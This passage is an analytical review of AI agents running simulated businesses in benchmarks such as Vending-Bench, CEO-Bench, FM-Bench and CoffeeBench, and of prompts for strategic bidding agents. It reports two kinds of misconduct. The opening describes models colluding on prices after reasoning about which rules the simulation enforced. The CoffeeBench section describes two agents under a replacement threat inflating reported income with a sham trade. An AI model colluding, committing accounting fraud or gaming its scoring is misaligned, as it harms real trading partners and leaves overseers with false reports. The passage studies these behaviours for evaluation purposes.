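The models often knew that they were in a simulation, and this affected their behaviour. Opus 4.8 once went ahead with a deal after reasoning that the simulation allowed agents to coordinate prices by message and that its tool for reporting unfair behaviour didn't list this as an offence. Another time, it turned down a deal because collusion was "probably against the rules". Here it was predicting what the simulation's designers would punish, which is a different skill from predicting what a competitor will do.

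Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors. Both models colluded despite these objections, perhaps because they had been told to maximise profit and threatened with shutdown, and perhaps also because they believed nobody real would be harmed.

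A few days before Andon Labs published its results, however, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of the company's recent models in its own tests. Both findings can be right, because a model may deceive more when its only goal is profit and its competitors are simulated businesses.

According to notes on a talk by Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs (AI Engineer, 2026), the test may show how an agent would treat a real customer, or only how it behaves when it believes nobody can be harmed. This ambiguity is a serious problem for predicting whether agents will cheat in real markets, but it matters less for judging whether they can model a rival. An agent that believes a competitor is simulated may be more willing to exploit it, but still has to work out what the competitor expects.

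## Long-horizon planning in simulated businesses

GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from its one-cent price cut the next day. An agent running a business for a year can also benefit from decisions that take weeks or months to show results. Most simulations of this kind score an agent by its final bank balance, which combines the effects of three abilities. The agent has to stay coherent, which means keeping track of its orders, bills and plans over thousands of steps. It has to invest, giving up money or time now to earn more later, as AI-Work agents do when they train instead of bidding. It also has to prepare for several possible futures, because it can't know which will happen.

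Suppose an agent has $80, one vending machine that earns $20 a week, and ten weeks to run the business. A second machine costs $60 and earns $15 a week, starting the week after purchase. A shortsighted agent that maximises each week's profit never buys the second machine and ends with $280. A planner buys it in week 1, earns $135 from it over the next nine weeks and ends with $355. After week 5, the planner would no longer buy the machine, because it could not earn more than it cost.

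Now suppose a $50 repair bill might arrive at the end of week 1, and the business closes with nothing if the agent can't pay. An agent that has just bought the second machine will have only $40 by then. If it waits until week 2 to buy, it can pay the bill. Waiting costs $15 if no bill arrives and saves the business if one does, so the agent should wait if the chance of a bill is above about 5%.

The final balance is a poor measure of how well an agent planned. If no bill arrives, the reckless buyer ends with $355 and the careful planner with $340. A planner that decides to wait before buying the second machine and then forgets to buy it ends with $280, the same as an agent that never considered it.

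### From breakdowns to steady profits

The first version of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) mainly tested coherence, using a business in which every task was easy. The agent ordered stock by email, filled the machine, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. It had no competitors, started with $500 and could send up to 2,000 messages. It saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could store notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

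Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, and o3-mini with $907. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. Four of the nine models lost money on average, and even Sonnet's worst run ended with $476.

In its shortest run, Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it couldn't fill the machine. It misread the bankruptcy rule, decided to close the business, and then tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee the simulation kept charging. Every model had runs that went off course, and few recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the context filled up, so a lack of memory was probably not the main cause. Sonnet also wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never reread them.

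Vending-Bench 2 adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI, each model's score is an average over five runs. Claude Opus 5 scored $11,182 in July 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, a figure it calculated rather than observed in human play.

A rising score on Vending-Bench 2 is better evidence that an agent can stay coherent than that it can invest for the long term. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) examines how Claude Fable 5's balance on that benchmark grew to about $5,700 on average. Once the agent had found suppliers and products that worked, it could make steady gains by restocking and selling. It never had to accept a long period of losses for a later return.

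### When more reasoning lowered profit

With its reasoning effort set to "Max", Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on Vending-Bench 2 than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. It did much better when Andon Labs reran the test at "High". At Max, it wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled the context sooner, so it had to summarise its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suggests that it earned less at Max because each summary lost details it needed later.

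Opus 4.8's notes fit this explanation. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and built up a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization. It also sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership".

But memory can't explain the whole gap. At High, Opus 4.8 used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7 did at Max, but still earned less. The effort setting also affects how the model makes each decision, not only how fast its context fills. Running Opus 4.8 at Max with a much larger context would separate the two effects. If Andon Labs is right, most of the lost profit should come back in that run.

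### Three tests that separate planning better

Three newer simulations, *CEO-Bench*, *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), make it easier to see whether agents invest and prepare as well as stay coherent.

| | CEO-Bench | FM-Bench | CoffeeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Software start-up | Football club | Coffee roaster |
| Horizon | 500 days, in weekly turns | 20 seasons, with 340 to 400 decision points | 90 days, with up to 20 actions a day |
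| Other agents | None, only a scripted competitor | 15 scripted clubs, or 14 other models and one scripted club | Five firms run by Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of them a direct rival |
| Memory | A file the agent writes; the rest of its history leaves the context every week | A notebook the agent writes; each decision point starts a new conversation | 1 million tokens of history, which the agent summarises when they are nearly full |
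| Tools | 34 business tools, a database and Python | 26 game tools | Trading commands and a computer terminal for notes and scripts |
| Best model | Claude Fable 5, $12.6 million in its best run | Claude Fable 5, 90.9 points on average | Claude Sonnet 5.5, $15,925 on average |
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | 17.1 points | $3,163 |
| Estimate of what is possible | About $2.2 billion | 95.5 points, from a script that sees hidden information | About $33,400 |
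| People | Not tested | 74.6 points for the best of six new players | Not tested |

None of the three includes a baseline that maximises only current-period profit, which would show how much of each score requires looking ahead. The fixed rules come closest, but their designers built some investment or preparation into all of them.

### Accepting a loss to grow

A CEO-Bench agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has on the last day. If its cash falls below zero, the run ends. Advertising and product development cost money immediately, while customers pay monthly and research takes days or weeks. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and social media.

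In its best run, Claude Fable 5 let its cash fall to about $626,000 by day 30, then built it up to $12.6 million. An agent that tried to protect its balance from week to week would not have accepted the early loss. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved much like such an agent, cutting spending early and repeatedly choosing to wait, and its best run ended with about $71,000.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million in its best run and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $2.4 million. The other 13 models finished below $1 million. The best runs make the three leading models look more reliable than they were, since each also went bankrupt at least once in three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did so twice, at around day 190. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through a run but ended its best complete run with $33,000, which suggests that growing the business and keeping the gains were different skills.

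The leaders also chose their investments more carefully. Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into improvements for particular groups of customers, which the simulated competitor is slower to match. The share was 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt within 59 days in every run.

Some of the agents' notes and code contained contingency plans. On day 469, Fable 5 wrote a program that forecast its final cash if 90%, 85% or 65% of the customers due to pay that week renewed. The program also included a 40% case, in which the agent would switch to a cheaper service and cut spending to the minimum. The 85% and 90% cases gave final balances of $12.60 million and $12.65 million, and the run ended at $12.63 million. Little was at stake, because the agent already had $12.59 million.

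Chen and colleagues offer two broader measures of planning. The first is how often agents write the word "if", which Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did more than three weaker models. This is weak evidence, since an agent can write "if" without preparing for anything. The second, more useful measure is how accurately agents forecast their cash four weeks ahead, which they had to do every week. In the early weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were much more accurate than the same three models. However, the weekly request may itself have prompted agents to look ahead.

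No model beat the fixed rule. It sets its prices at the start, then spends $6,000 a day improving the product for one customer group and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to that group. It stops this spending if cash falls to $100,000. The comparison is unfair to the models because Chen and colleagues picked this rule as the best of 24 after running them all on the random seed the models faced. The rule also always uses the most effective advertising channel, which agents have to discover for themselves. Still, its result shows that a strategy chosen in advance can reach a high balance without planning during the run.

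In another experiment, Chen and colleagues shortened the game to 50 days and told the models so. No model finished with more money than it started with, and they conclude that models are also weak at coordinating decisions towards short-term goals. But 50 days may be too short for much investment to pay off, since Fable 5 was still down $374,000 on day 30 of its best run of the longer game. If so, the right plan was to spend very little, and it would be more informative to measure how much the models cut their investment in the shorter game.

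### Knowing when to stop investing

FM-Bench measures long-horizon planning more directly. An agent runs a football club for 20 seasons, trading players, negotiating contracts and answering to a board that can fire it. Spending on facilities or the youth academy takes years to pay off, so an agent that plans ahead should invest for most of the game and cut back near the end, when too little time remains to benefit. A shortsighted agent would never invest, while one that invests out of habit would never stop.

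Claude Fable 5 made an average of 2.4 such investments per season in years 2 to 16 and 0.8 in years 17 to 20. GPT-5.6 Terra's average fell from 1.4 to 0.4. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 2.4 to 3.3, and it was still building facilities in year 19. Across the 15 models, those that cut back more tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.58). Chance alone would produce a link this strong about one time in 40. Wang and colleagues also examined five other behaviours, which makes a chance finding more likely, so the link needs confirming. The individual patterns are still what one would expect if some agents plan for the end and others don't.

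Higher-scoring models also kept less cash idle. Some of this link comes from the scoring, which counts cash above three times the annual wage bill at only 30% of its value. Models also differed in how early they acted on foreseeable deadlines. Fable 5 usually opened contract talks with players 18 months before their contracts ran out, while Opus 4.8 usually opened them 10 months before and left 20% of talks to the last six months.

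The rankings took a long time to settle. In one of the three worlds, the correlation with the final ranking was only 0.19 after five years and 0.78 after 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro led in years 5 and 10 but finished twelfth. A shorter test would have favored models that did well early, whether or not their success would last.

Fable 5 averaged 90.9, compared with 95.5 for the script that can read players' true abilities and the prices sellers will accept. The score is logarithmic, so if the whole gap came from growth in the club's value, the script's club would have gained nearly 60% more. None of the six people who tried the game had played it before. Four lost their clubs for good, and the other two scored 74.6 and 60.0, which would put both near the bottom of the models' ranking. Their results are weak evidence of how well an experienced player would do.

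All 15 models also competed in the same league, along with one scripted club. Fable 5 won again with 76.3 points, ahead of Muse Spark 1.1 with 62.5, and two models permanently lost their clubs. This league was run only once, so the order below first place could easily change in a repeat.

Opus 4.8's notes in that league show why a written plan is weak evidence of planning. In year 10, it wrote that it should spend its idle cash on better players. In year 19, it noted that its reserves counted for less than their full value and that it should spend them on young players. But it still ended the game with about 2.1 billion credits unspent.

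### Good bargaining and a dishonest plan

CoffeeBench should test investment well, because a roaster can pay $2,500 once to raise its processing capacity from 50 to 90 kilograms of coffee a day. The upgrade pays off only if the agent buys it early and can sell the extra coffee. In 24 runs with eight models, only one agent, running GPT-6 Astra, bought it.

Not buying the upgrade may have been the right choice rather than a failure to invest. According to Sugiura and colleagues, the farms can't grow enough to keep two roasters busy. If the roasters split the whole supply equally, each would process about 38 kilograms a day, well below the original limit. The upgrade also adds storage, which might help before a festival that raises demand, but that alone may not justify the price. The results would look the same whether an agent had worked this out or never considered the upgrade.

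Changing the rival's behaviour would show whether an agent skips the upgrade after thinking it through or because it never considers it. If the other roaster did nothing, the upgrade would add about $16,000 to profit under the study's optimistic assumptions. An agent that had thought it through should then buy the upgrade on the first day, while one that never considers it would still not buy it.

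The best models in the main experiment outperformed the rest mostly because they bargained better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged $15,925 over three runs and GPT-6 Astra $14,369, while the next best, Claude Opus 5.5, made $5,577. Both leaders sold their coffee at higher prices than the other models. Sonnet also offered farmers 15% less than they asked, compared with 2 to 9% less for the others. It paid about $4 a kilogram when other models paid $5 to $7, so much of its extra profit came from paying farmers less.

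Opus 5.5 planned carefully. On day 14, it forecast that its cash would fall to about $550 on day 19, and decided to pay its bills on the due date from then on instead of early. This was sensible planning a few days ahead, but Opus 5.5 still earned less than rivals that planned less well, because it sold at much thinner margins.

The clearest long-range plan in CoffeeBench was a form of accounting fraud. In a separate set of 30-day runs, Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached a net income of $8,000. In one condition, the accounting rules did not reduce the value of overpriced stock at the end. GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters. On day 4 of one run, one agent suggested that each roaster sell the other a kilogram of cheap coffee for $12,000 near day 26. Both would hold the coffee they bought until the run ended, and payment would be due only after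 that. Each could then report a profit of almost $12,000, while recording the coffee it had bought as an asset rather than a cost.

The two agents made the trade on day 7. On days 14 and 15, one of them turned down real orders from retailers because roasting more coffee would have used up the $12,000 kilogram first. It gave up income to protect its final score two weeks later, as a planner would. The plan also depended on the payment terms, the end date and the rival's consent. Two Astra agents made such trades in all three runs under these rules, but in only one of three runs when the simulator reduced the value of overpriced stock at the end.

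These runs show that Astra can plan backwards from a distant date. They are weaker evidence that it does so by default, because the prompt included a hard target and a threat to replace the agent. In the main experiment, which had neither, no agent traded with its rival or sent it a message.

### Tests with less to say about planning

*EcoGym* (2026), by the OPPO AI Agent Team, has one agent at a time run a vending business, work as a freelancer or manage an online platform for 365 simulated days. The agent can see only its last 128 steps. Gemini 3 Pro did best at vending, with a net worth of $11,272, and at freelancing, with an income of $2,697. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the platform but worst at freelancing, with an income of $242. These results could mean that a model can plan well in one business and badly in another, or only that it understands some businesses better.

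In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent with a notebook and 18 tools runs 20 vending machines for 180 days without competitors. Four of the five models ended with less than a rule-based system for managing stock did.

*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the MarketBench study of self-assessment, tested 20 models as competing retailers. Agents saw past prices, slogans and sales. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the largest average profit, 36,589 on starting funds of 22,500. But the game lasted only six rounds, too few to test long-horizon planning.

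### How much comes from notes, code and tools

As in the coding tests, results depend partly on the scaffold. Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two programs built for software work, and compared these runs with runs in their own minimal scaffold. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day in the software tools and earned less. They suspect that instructions written for programming made the agents less active. In CoffeeBench, the ranking of models stayed nearly the same when the scaffold changed. Opus 5.5's average profit was $12,194 in one scaffold and $5,577 in the other, but that gap could be chance because each average came from three runs with very uneven results.

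Scaffolds also help agents stay coherent. At every decision point in FM-Bench, the agent automatically receives its league position, cash, injuries, pending offers, warnings and recent actions, so it doesn't have to remember that an offer is about to expire. This help is probably part of the reason all 15 models lasted 20 seasons against scripted clubs, sometimes after losing a job and starting again. The original Vending-Bench gave agents much less of this help.

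In FM-Bench, an agent can keep its intentions, such as a decision to sell a player next winter, only in a notebook, which starts empty. Without it, the agent would have to work out its strategy again at each decision point. The notebook makes a 20-year plan possible, but the model has to come up with the plan, write it down and follow it.

It is less clear what good notes look like, because how much an agent rewrites them doesn't predict its success very well. Wang and colleagues measured how much each notebook changed from season to season, on a scale from 0 for a complete rewrite to 1 for no change. They say an agent can fail by only adding text or by rewriting so much that no plan survives. Their example of the first is GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.91 but finished fourth of 15. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with a score of 0.31, almost as close to the middle of the scale as Fable 5's 0.39.

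An agent can automate part of running a business by writing code. In the CoffeeBench run that Sugiura and colleagues examined, GPT-6 Astra gave more than half of its trading commands through a program it had written. The program accepted offers above a minimum price, paid bills when they were due and put unsold stock up for sale. An agent that writes such a program doesn't have to remember its decisions every day, which guards against the simple forgetting that derailed some runs of the original Vending-Bench.

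At the lowest effort setting, Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 stopped writing scripts. Astra's profit fell to $4,538 and Sonnet's to $3,705. The missing scripts may explain part of this, but the agents also reasoned less about every other decision and sold much less coffee. Six of the eight models earned less at low effort, whereas Opus 4.8 earned more at low effort on Vending-Bench 2. CoffeeBench agents had a million tokens of context, so extra reasoning was less likely to push out information they needed. That fits Andon Labs' explanation, although the models and businesses also differ.

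An experimenter could help separate planning from execution by having Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 swap notebooks and clubs halfway through a football game. If Opus 4.8 then spent its cash and cut back on facilities in the final years, its main weakness would be in making or recording plans. If it let the cash pile up again, the weakness would be in acting on them, as its own notes from year 10 suggest.

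## What explicit prompting adds

Chiu and colleagues also ran AI-Work with what they call Strategic Self-Improving Agents (SSA), whose prompt told them to use all three capabilities. Each round, before choosing whether to bid or train, an SSA must write its reasoning under three headings. Under the first, it estimates its real skills from its ratings and recent results, and considers whether to train more. Under the second, it works out who dominates each kind of job, how aggressively they bid and which jobs attract less competition. Under the third, it makes a long-term plan, weighing for example whether to undercut a rival now or build a reputation for better-paid jobs later.

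The comparison agents used two common general-purpose prompts. The chain-of-thought prompt adds only the line "Let's think step by step." The ReAct prompt tells the agent to write its reasoning as a series of thoughts, observations and actions. All the agents ran on GPT-5 and could take the same actions.

### How much more the SSA agents earned

| | SSA | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
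| Average income | $634 ± 99 | $419 ± 103 | $537 ± 229 |
| Market share | 14.3% ± 2.7 | 9.7% ± 2.6 | 9.3% ± 4.0 |
| Win rate | 59.5% | 44.3% | 45.7% |
| Rounds spent training | 7.1% | 13.9% | 9.2% |
| Average budget of first-choice job | $7.70 | $8.10 | $8.80 |
| Winning bid, as a share of the budget | 82% | 77% | 87% |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. SSA agents earned about 50% more than chain-of-thought agents and 18% more than ReAct agents. The lead over ReAct is uncertain because the interval for ReAct's income contains the whole interval for SSA's.

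The ReAct agents may also have played in richer markets. Dividing income by market share gives a rough total market size of $4,400 for SSA, $4,300 for chain of thought and $5,700 for ReAct. That would explain why ReAct agents earned more than chain-of-thought agents despite having a slightly smaller share. Market share is therefore the fairer measure, and the two ordinary prompts achieved about the same share.

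It is unclear how much data these averages are based on. The first version of the paper attributes them to 14 runs, each averaged over ten traces, while the revised version attributes them to 25 markets in one place and 10 runs in another. These descriptions are hard to reconcile because the averages are the same each time, and the width of the intervals depends on which description is right.

The two kinds of prompt printed in the first version also have different payment rules. Comparison agents receive their full bid for any job they win, but SSA agents are paid less for poor work. An agent that believes this has an extra reason to stick to jobs it does well, whatever its prompt says about self-assessment. The revised paper describes one shared set of rules, yet reports the same averages. If Chiu and colleagues used the prompts printed in the first version, part of SSA's lead could come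 from this difference.

SSA agents got ahead even though they trained less often than the others. They aimed at somewhat cheaper jobs and won more of them. They also specialised more, scoring 0.78 on an index where 1 means having a single skill, compared with 0.65 for chain of thought and 0.71 for ReAct. Their lead seems to come more from good judgement about where to compete than from patient investment in training.

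SSA's lead over chain of thought held up in larger markets. Chiu and colleagues tested six market sizes, from 8 to 128 agents, and gave half the agents in each market the SSA prompt and half the chain-of-thought prompt. The SSA agents earned more at every size, between 1.22 and 2.05 times as much. If the prompts were equally good, the same one would come out ahead at all six sizes only about one time in 32. The size of the lead is much less certain, because each market size had only five runs.

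All these figures measure an advantage over particular rivals. When GPT-5 competed with the baseline prompt and its rivals were mostly other models, it earned an average of $703. That is more than it earned here with the SSA prompt. An SSA agent competing against chain-of-thought agents gains partly by taking jobs they would have won, so its lead could disappear if every agent had the same prompt.

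### Which part of the prompt helps

Chiu and colleagues tested every combination of the prompt's three parts, using eight versions of the agent, including a plain ReAct agent with none of the parts. All eight competed in each of ten markets. An equal share of the income would be 12.5%. The agent with all three parts got about 18%, and the one with none got about 8%.

Across all the combinations, adding the self-assessment part of the prompt raised an agent's share by 4.6 percentage points. The part on rivals added 3.0 points and the planning part 2.7. If the three gains added up, an agent would get 17.7% with the full prompt and 7.4% with the plain one, which is close to the actual shares. The parts therefore seem to help separately, so that an agent doesn't need to assess itself first to benefit from thinking about its rivals.

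The first version of the paper reported that the planning part had little or no effect, and suggested that the models already plan without being told to. The revised paper reports a significant gain from all three parts, which removes the basis for that suggestion. The inference was weak anyway, because a planning prompt might also have no effect if planning doesn't help in this market, or if the prompt doesn't make agents any better at it.

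The revised paper puts the odds of seeing each gain by chance at less than one in 10,000, which is far too low. Chiu and colleagues measured each agent's share in ten periods of ten rounds, giving 800 results from eight agents in ten markets. Treating all 800 as independent gives roughly the reported odds, but these results, like the segments used to score agents' reasoning, are not independent. An agent that wins a few jobs by luck in the first period gets a better rating, which helps it win in the second, so ten high shares in a row may all come from one lucky start.

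Shares in the same market are also linked because they have to add up to 100%. If one agent does well, the other seven must do worse on average.

In the extreme case where every agent kept the same share for the whole game, the 800 results would carry only as much information as 80. By a rough calculation, the gain from self-assessment would then be barely significant, and the other two gains could easily be due to chance. The effective number of results must lie somewhere between 80 and 800. A better analysis would average each agent's share over the whole game and compare the agents within each of the ten markets.

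Even if all three gains are real, they come from paragraphs of prompt text that overlap in the capabilities they prompt. In the self-assessment paragraph, the agent is finally asked whether it should train more, which is a planning decision. In the planning paragraph, it is asked whether to compete in a crowded market, which depends on rivals. The self-assessment paragraph helped most, but this doesn't show that self-assessment is the most valuable of the three capabilities.

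### Headings, hints and prompt length

The SSA prompt is about 1,150 tokens long, compared with about 790 for the other two. It also contains hints about what works in the market. Chiu and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out whether length, hints or the three headings produced the gain.

In the first experiment, one group of agents had the three headings with a single general sentence under each, such as an instruction to consider what other agents are doing. Another group had no headings but received the hints as plain advice, including that a rating may not reflect an agent's true skill and that the agent should look for jobs with less competition. The second experiment replaced the SSA headings with other sets of three headings, in prompts of similar length. The shares are smaller than before, apparently because more agents competed in each market.

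| Experiment | Prompt | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the SSA prompt | Full SSA prompt | 7.9% ± 1.0 |
| | Headings only | 6.2% ± 0.9 |
| | Hints only | 5.0% ± 0.7 |
| | Chain of thought | 4.3% ± 0.7 |
| Other headings | Full SSA prompt | 6.1% ± 1.1 |
| | Value, timing and market position | 4.7% ± 0.9 |
| | Risk, resources and scenarios | 3.8% ± 0.9 |
| | Chain of thought | 3.6% ± 0.8 |
| | Information, options and commitment | 3.3% ± 0.7 |
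| | Clarity, historical reflection and decision audit | 2.4% ± 0.7 |

A longer prompt doesn't help by itself. The two prompts at the bottom are about as long as SSA and also require three sections of reasoning, but agents that used them did no better than chain-of-thought agents. One of these prompts, which told agents to gather information, list their options and then commit, may have done harm by discouraging investment. Agents that used it trained in only 1.8% of rounds, compared with 8.5% for SSA.

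In the main comparison, SSA agents wrote about 63% more text than chain-of-thought agents, so they may have done better just because they reasoned more. But agents given the irrelevant headings also wrote about several topics each round, and this didn't help them, so the subject of the extra reasoning seems to matter.

The headings alone account for just over half of the gain over chain of thought. Hints alone add much less, and may add nothing, since their interval overlaps with that of chain of thought. Chiu and colleagues conclude that structure matters more than knowledge. But "structure" is a slightly misleading name for the headings, because they also tell the agent what to think about. An agent that has to write a paragraph on its rivals every round will consider them every round, but it can ignore a hint about them.

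It is less certain that these three headings are the best ones. SSA's interval overlaps with that of the best alternative, and it is unclear what that alternative was. The paper prints a prompt about value, timing and market position, but its results section describes the same condition as outcome visualisation, failure analysis and pattern recognition. The printed prompt covers many of the same topics as SSA, including the agent's current skills, whether to invest in them first and whether to specialise. If that prompt was the one used, SSA's lead over it would be weak evidence that the three capabilities are the right way to divide up the problem.

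### Changing markets

Chiu and colleagues also tested whether SSA agents adapt to market changes better than ReAct agents. In one experiment, they varied how much clients cared about price. SSA agents bid 33% lower for the most price-sensitive clients than for the least, and ReAct agents bid 26% lower. Both adjusted in the right direction, so the agents had most of this ability without the SSA prompt.

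A second experiment had two kinds of job, one paying about $10 and the other about $1, which swapped pay at round 30. SSA agents increased the share of their bids that went to the newly valuable jobs by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for ReAct agents. Chiu and colleagues take this as a sign that SSA agents adapt more readily. But ReAct agents shifted their training towards the new skill by 62 points, compared with 20 for SSA agents. The experiment doesn't show which group responded better, since bidding immediately makes sense if no rival is good at the new jobs yet, while an agent that expects to lose without training has reason to train first.

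In the third experiment, the one with recessions, SSA agents trained in 8.9% of normal rounds and 25.3% of recession rounds. ReAct agents trained in 2.3% and 14.0%. The ReAct rate therefore rose about sixfold, while the SSA rate nearly tripled. The intervals are very wide, at ±13 points for SSA in recessions and ±18 for ReAct.

The available work falls from about $9 per agent in a normal round to about 16 cents in a recession, so an agent that cares even slightly about later rounds has enough reason to train.

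The increase could also be explained by agents simply training when there is nothing to bid on. There are 16 possible jobs, and each has a 10% chance of appearing in a recession round, so about 18.5% of recession rounds have no jobs. If SSA agents trained in every round without jobs, and otherwise as often as in normal times, they would train in about 26% of recession rounds, almost exactly the rate that Chiu and colleagues measured. Under the same rule, ReAct agents would train in about 20% of recession rounds, which is within the margin of error of their measured 14%.

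Training may not be the best use of a recession round when jobs are available. An agent that bids and wins nothing improves its skill as much as one that trains, although it is told only that it may receive feedback. Some agents described recessions in their reasoning as a good time to invest, so they noticed the downturn. But they trained as often as one would expect if the recession had not changed their attitude to investment.

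### Releasing an ability or supplying a strategy

The SSA prompt might help through elicitation, if GPT-5 can already assess itself, model rivals and plan, but often doesn't unless told to. It might also help because the people who wrote the prompt worked out a good strategy and included it, in which case the improvement would be better evidence of their ability than of the model's.

The headings-only prompt is the best evidence for elicitation. It contains three general sentences and no advice about ratings, prices or neglected jobs. Agents still had to work out from the market data how good they were and which rivals to avoid, and their market share was nearly two points higher than that of chain-of-thought agents. Most of the full prompt also consists of questions, and a question like "Where are the underserved niches with less competition?" doesn't tell an agent which jobs those are.

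But a well-chosen question can reveal much of the answer. Asking whether a rating is accurate suggests that it may not be, and asking about neglected jobs suggests bidding on them. SSA agents did aim at cheaper jobs and specialise more. Chiu and colleagues also revised the prompt to suit the kinds of reasoning they thought such markets require. The share was 6.2% with headings alone and rose to 7.9% with this more detailed guidance, but that part of the gain is harder to attribute to the model.

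*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) provides a much clearer case of a prompt supplying the strategy. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate, make alliances and fight over territory. Mistral-Small, a small model with no special training for the game, ordered its units to stay where they were 58.9% of the time. The researchers rewrote the prompt three times to make it more aggressive. The last version told players that staying put never wins and that they must name the territory they would capture. With that version, Mistral-Small kept its units in place 24.1% of the time.

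Another small model, Devstral-Small, won 3 of 10 games with the original prompt and 9 of 10 with the final revision. A gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in 50. The researchers had noticed what the models were doing wrong and told them what to do instead, so the decision to attack more came from the prompt. The model still had to decide where to attack, and the revised prompts also made its orders more likely to succeed, so some of the gain may reflect ability the model already had.

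If a prompt releases an ability the model already has, it shouldn't help weak models that lack the ability. If it supplies a strategy, weak models should gain most, because strong ones are more likely to find the strategy themselves. Duffy and colleagues found that smaller models responded particularly well to better prompts, which fits the view that prompts supplied a strategy in their game. The SSA comparisons all used GPT-5, so they can't show whether weaker models gain more. Running the headings-only and hints-only prompts on both GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, which earned far less than GPT-5 with the baseline prompt, would be a first test.

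Another useful test would put agents in a market where the prompt's hints are wrong. For example, neglected jobs could damage an agent's rating however well it does them. An SSA agent that is modelling its market should notice the damage and move to other jobs, while one that is just following the suggestion in its prompt would keep looking for neglected jobs and lose money.

On present evidence, the gain probably comes partly from the headings, which seem to draw out some ability that GPT-5 doesn't fully use with an ordinary prompt, and partly from the detailed questions, which add some strategy. Liu and van der Schaar propose a standard that depends on who makes the decisions along the way. By that standard, the reasoning under both prompts could still count as the agent's own, even though it was prompted.

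### What happens when the model has more room to think

Chiu and colleagues ran their agents at minimal reasoning effort, which is another reason not to treat the SSA lead as a measure of what GPT-5 leaves unused. GPT-5 defaults to medium effort, and the minimal setting almost eliminates the hidden reasoning it can write before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* recommends minimal effort for simple jobs such as extracting or reformatting text, and advises against it for planning with several steps.

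Prompts probably matter most at minimal reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* says that performance can vary more with the prompt at this setting than at higher ones. Telling the model to plan also matters more, because it has fewer reasoning tokens to plan on its own. The guide recommends prompts like those for GPT-4.1, an older model without hidden reasoning. It also reports that performance on harder tasks improves if the model starts its answer by summarising its thinking. The SSA prompt similarly makes the agent write out an analysis before it acts. At higher effort, a chain-of-thought agent might do much of this analysis without being asked.

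OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT‑5* reproduces a post by Alex Duffy, the Diplomacy study's lead author, with a chart of scores under basic and improved prompts. Duffy notes a gap between the two for GPT-5 at minimal effort. AI-Work tested the same model at the same effort setting in a very different game, so the Diplomacy result supports the finding that strategic prompts help at that setting. It doesn't show whether they would still help at high effort.

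Some evidence suggests that prompts add less for newer models. The same guide says that GPT-5 often needs less scaffolding than older models, and that shorter instructions can work better. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) found that switching from an older model to GPT-5 fixed chart-reading errors that changing the prompt did not. But chart reading has a known goal and a right answer. In a market, part of the difficulty is deciding what to think about, and prompts may still help with that even when a model reasons well.

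A prompt can also become harmful as models improve. OpenAI reports that the developers of the code editor Cursor had told earlier models to gather information thoroughly before answering. GPT-5 already did this, and on small tasks the instruction led it to search repeatedly when it could have answered from memory. Cursor got better results by softening the instruction. The SSA prompt could similarly lead a model that already studies its rivals to spend too long on old market data, or to change a good strategy because it has to write a new plan every round.

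Prompts still change how later models behave in tasks that call for these capabilities. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs before estimating success, two of the three seemed to find real faults. The models could find the faults but often didn't look for them, and the SSA prompt tries to address a similar problem. Yao and colleagues moved Gemini 3.1 Pro to the Nash equilibrium by telling it to consider only the current round. Their prompt changed the agent's goal, so the result is weaker evidence that asking for strategic thought makes a reasoning model more strategic.

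Low effort is also used outside the laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 use no hidden reasoning unless the developer turns it on, and prompting is important when it is off. The guide suggests encouraging the model to outline its steps before answering. A business that runs a bidding agent on the default setting to save money could therefore benefit from something like the SSA prompt, even if the same agent with more reasoning would not.

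Running the SSA, headings-only and chain-of-thought prompts at both minimal and high effort would separate the possibilities. If the chain-of-thought agents caught up with the SSA agents at high effort, GPT-5 could evidently work out what to think about by itself, and the original gap would mostly be due to a lack of room to reason. If they caught up only with the headings-only agents, the SSA prompt's remaining lead would come from the strategy written into it. If neither gap closed, GPT-5 would still need to be told to consider its own abilities and its rivals, even with more room to reason.

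## Separating the effect of competition from the effect of training

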